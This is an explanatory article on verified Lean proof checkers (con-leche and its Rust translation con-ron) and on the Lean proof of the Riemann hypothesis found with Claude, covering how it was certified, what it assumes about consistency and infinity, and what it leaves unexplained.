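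He first tried having the checker justify every step of every proof in a simple version of set theory. This would have certified each accepted proof without certifying the checker. Breitner and Claude got it to work on a sizeable part of Mathlib, but the extra bookkeeping made it too slow.

His later work led to con-leche, a proof checker written in Lean. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that Claude wrote the checker and proved it correct under Breitner's close supervision. Claude proved that every collection of definitions and proofs that con-leche accepts has a model in set theory, constructed along the lines of Carneiro's interpretation. A contradiction has no model, so con-leche never accepts a proof of one. It is also fast, checking all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds with eight parallel threads.

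The proof of this theorem assumes that the set theory in question is consistent, and better programming can't remove that assumption. Suppose Lean could prove, without it, that con-leche never accepts a proof of 0 = 1. If con-leche accepts every correct Lean proof, Lean would then have proved its own logic consistent. By the second incompleteness theorem, that logic would be inconsistent, so the proof would guarantee nothing.

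A checker can avoid the assumption only by rejecting some correct proofs. For example, Lean could in principle prove that a checker is safe if it accepts only proofs in the first ten universes, because higher universes provide a model of the lower ones. Harrison's proof for the version of HOL Light without infinite sets worked the same way.

Con-leche's theorem covers its checking algorithm, but not the compiler that translates it or the software it relies on while running. Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into the programming language Rust, and proved in Lean that the translation, con-ron, follows the same algorithm. Lean's compiler and Rust's are unlikely to have exactly the same fault, so a proof that passes both checkers is fairly safe from such errors. Lean now also includes a version of the official kernel that stops when it detects corrupted memory instead of risking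 a wrong answer.

The official kernel checked the proof that con-leche is correct, so some circularity remains. A fault in that kernel would matter here only if that proof depended on it. Checking the proof with other programs reduces this risk, but people eventually have to trust some program without a proof of its correctness.

### The Riemann hypothesis

For a complex number s with real part greater than 1, the zeta function ζ(s) is the sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + …, and it extends in one natural way to every other complex number except 1. It equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured that all its other zeros have real part ½. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*, explains that this conjecture implies the best possible bound on how far the number of primes up to a given size can stray from its expected value.

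Levent Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which he found with Claude, appeared on 20 November 2026 as 175,187 Lean files. It also covers a generalisation of the hypothesis to related functions called Dirichlet L-functions.

Mathlib already contained a formal statement of the original hypothesis. The statement is that for every complex number s, if ζ(s) = 0 and s is neither 1 nor a negative even integer, then the real part of s is ½. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* tests this statement by removing its conditions one at a time. Without the condition about negative even integers, the statement is false because ζ(−2) = 0.

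The formal statement includes the condition that s is not 1 because a function in Lean must have a value everywhere. ζ(1) is undefined in mathematics, but Mathlib's construction gives it a meaningless value of about −0.977. An early version of the statement left out the condition, until Buzzard and Jordan Ellenberg pointed out the risk. If the value had been 0, that version would have been false for a reason unrelated to Riemann's question. Since the value is not 0, the versions with and without the condition are provably equivalent in Lean.

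On 21 November the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the result, using Buzzard's four questions as criteria:

- Experts in Lean and number theory had carefully examined Mathlib's statement.
- Dozens of people had compiled the code and obtained the same exported proof.
- Volunteers put the statement in a file of its own that used only Mathlib, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem was the same.
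- Lean's official kernel, con-leche, con-ron and several checkers by other people accepted the proof.

The checkers read an exported file that contained only the proof and could not run any code, so harmful instructions hidden in the original files could not have interfered with them.

Rubinstein (2026, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*) ran further checks at the University of Waterloo and confirmed that the theorems depend on no axioms beyond Lean's three standard ones. Nanoda checked all 1,484,729 definitions and intermediate results that the proof needs and found no errors.

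Williams writes that the proof could be wrong only if all the checkers had unnoticed faults at the same time. But the formal statement could also be wrong, though this is very unlikely for one line that experts have examined so closely, or Lean's logic could be inconsistent. There is little reason to worry about either for the original hypothesis.

On 25 November Luke Sernau, colleagues at Anthropic and Claude released a much shorter proof of the same theorems. Jay (2026), in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行*, reports that the original took 21 hours to compile on a powerful server, while the new one takes one or two hours on an ordinary 12-core machine. The compact edition of the new proof has about 76,000 lines, and Rubinstein found that it passes all six kernels now supplied with Lean. The two proofs use different versions of Mathlib. Artificial Wasteland reports that the main definitions are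 the same in both, but some of the definitions they depend on differ, and nobody had formally checked that the two versions are equivalent.

### What the proof assumes about infinity

The Riemann hypothesis is about complex numbers, but it is equivalent to a universal arithmetical statement. Jeffrey Lagarias gave a simple version in 2002. For a positive whole number n, let σ(n) be the sum of all the numbers that divide n, and let Hₙ be 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n. The Riemann hypothesis is true exactly when, for every n,

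σ(n) ≤ Hₙ + e^(Hₙ) × ln(Hₙ).

For n = 12, the divisors are 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 and 12, which add up to 28, and the right-hand side is about 28.32. A computer can calculate the right-hand side to any number of decimal places, and if the inequality failed for some n, finitely many places would be enough to show it. Saying that the inequality holds for all n therefore amounts to saying that every number passes a computable test, where each number encodes a choice of n and a number of decimal places.

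This makes the proof convincing even to someone who thinks that inaccessible cardinals do not exist:

1. Lean's logic proves the Riemann hypothesis. Lagarias's equivalence has an ordinary proof that Lean's logic can reproduce, so Lean's logic also proves that the inequality holds for every n.
2. If Lean's logic is consistent, the inequality really does hold for every n, because a consistent theory with basic arithmetic proves no false universal arithmetical statement.
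3. By Lagarias's equivalence, the Riemann hypothesis is true.

The last step uses ordinary analysis but no inaccessible cardinals. Readers don't have to search 17 million lines to find out whether the proof uses high universes. They need only believe that Lean's logic is consistent. This assumption is stronger than the consistency of ZFC but much weaker than the existence of the sets that Lean's logic describes.

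A machine-checked proof adds little information when its conclusion obviously follows from the assumption that the proof system is consistent. For example, a Lean proof that the 215-state machine searching for contradictions in ZF runs for ever would give nobody a new reason to believe it, because anyone who believes that Lean's logic is consistent must already believe that ZF is. The Riemann hypothesis does not obviously follow from Lean's consistency, so the proof of it does add information.

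Consistency would not be enough for the twin prime conjecture. *Reflections on Trusting Lean* uses this conjecture as its example, in a form that mentions only addition and multiplication: for every a there is a b such that neither a + b nor a + b + 2 is a product of two whole numbers greater than 1.

If Lean accepted a proof of the twin prime conjecture, its logic would also prove that a pair of twin primes exists above any given number, such as 10^100. But a consistent theory can still prove that a number with some property exists when none does.

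One therefore has to assume that whenever Lean's logic proves that some number passes a computable test, some standard number does pass it. Someone who accepts that there are at least n inaccessible cardinals for every n does not need to assume this separately, because in Carneiro's interpretation Lean's whole numbers are then a copy of the standard ones. Bresolin and Mamino conclude that such a mathematician should accept the twin prime conjecture if given a Lean proof of it. Someone who accepts only that the existence of these cardinals is consistent would need a further reason to do so.

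A theorem with an explicit bound could remove this difficulty. Suppose Lean verified a proof that there is always a pair of twin primes between a and 2^a whenever a is at least 10. A computer could test this for each a with a finite search, so the theorem would be a universal arithmetical statement, and the consistency of the axioms would again be enough to guarantee its truth. A sceptic about large cardinals should therefore ask for an explicit bound, which would probably interest number theorists anyway.

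### What the proof does not explain

Alpöge released the proof with a four-page note but no full written argument. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that his attempts to have Claude write a readable version ran to more than 250,000 pages. Maksym Radziwill of New York University objected that mathematics is about the question "why?", which the proof "doesn't answer … at all". He also found nonsensical statements in the note.

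The Lean code shows which results depend on which others, so mathematicians can at least study the proof's structure. Jay reports that the final argument accounts for only 6.6% of the original proof. Most of the rest formalises existing theories that Lean's library lacked. Only one of the original files contained comments. Volunteers tried to shorten the proof by deleting unused code, but this removed at most about 8%, and the shortened version never compiled. Sernau and his colleagues had to rewrite the proof. Their other edition, of about 300,000 lines, includes explanations for human readers.

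By Jay's rough conversion, the compact edition would correspond to fewer than 1,300 pages of ordinary mathematics, which is long for a proof but not unprecedented. The compact edition was written to minimise the number of lines, but a shorter formal proof is not always easier to understand.

On the same day, Ravi Vakil, the president of the American Mathematical Society, released a 940-page proposed proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis by Alessandro Masullo, who had not used AI. The mathematician Brian Conrad had been studying it for months and thought it looked good so far. Torres recounts that about eight hours later Vakil added a note that several readers, with the help of AI models, had reported problems. Mathematicians could begin to follow Masullo's reasoning immediately but could not be sure of his conclusion, whereas they were sure of Alpöge's conclusion before anyone understood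 the reasoning behind it.

With several AI systems, Rubinstein has started writing a readable account of Alpöge's proof for the zeta function. The 265-page second draft, dated 22 November, derives the Riemann hypothesis from an upper bound on a weighted sum over prime powers, together with two estimates that it proves from published theorems. It then reduces the upper bound to thirteen hypotheses in the language of classical number theory. Lean has checked a complete proof of the theorem, but the draft does not yet give a full, readable proof of any of the thirteen hypotheses.
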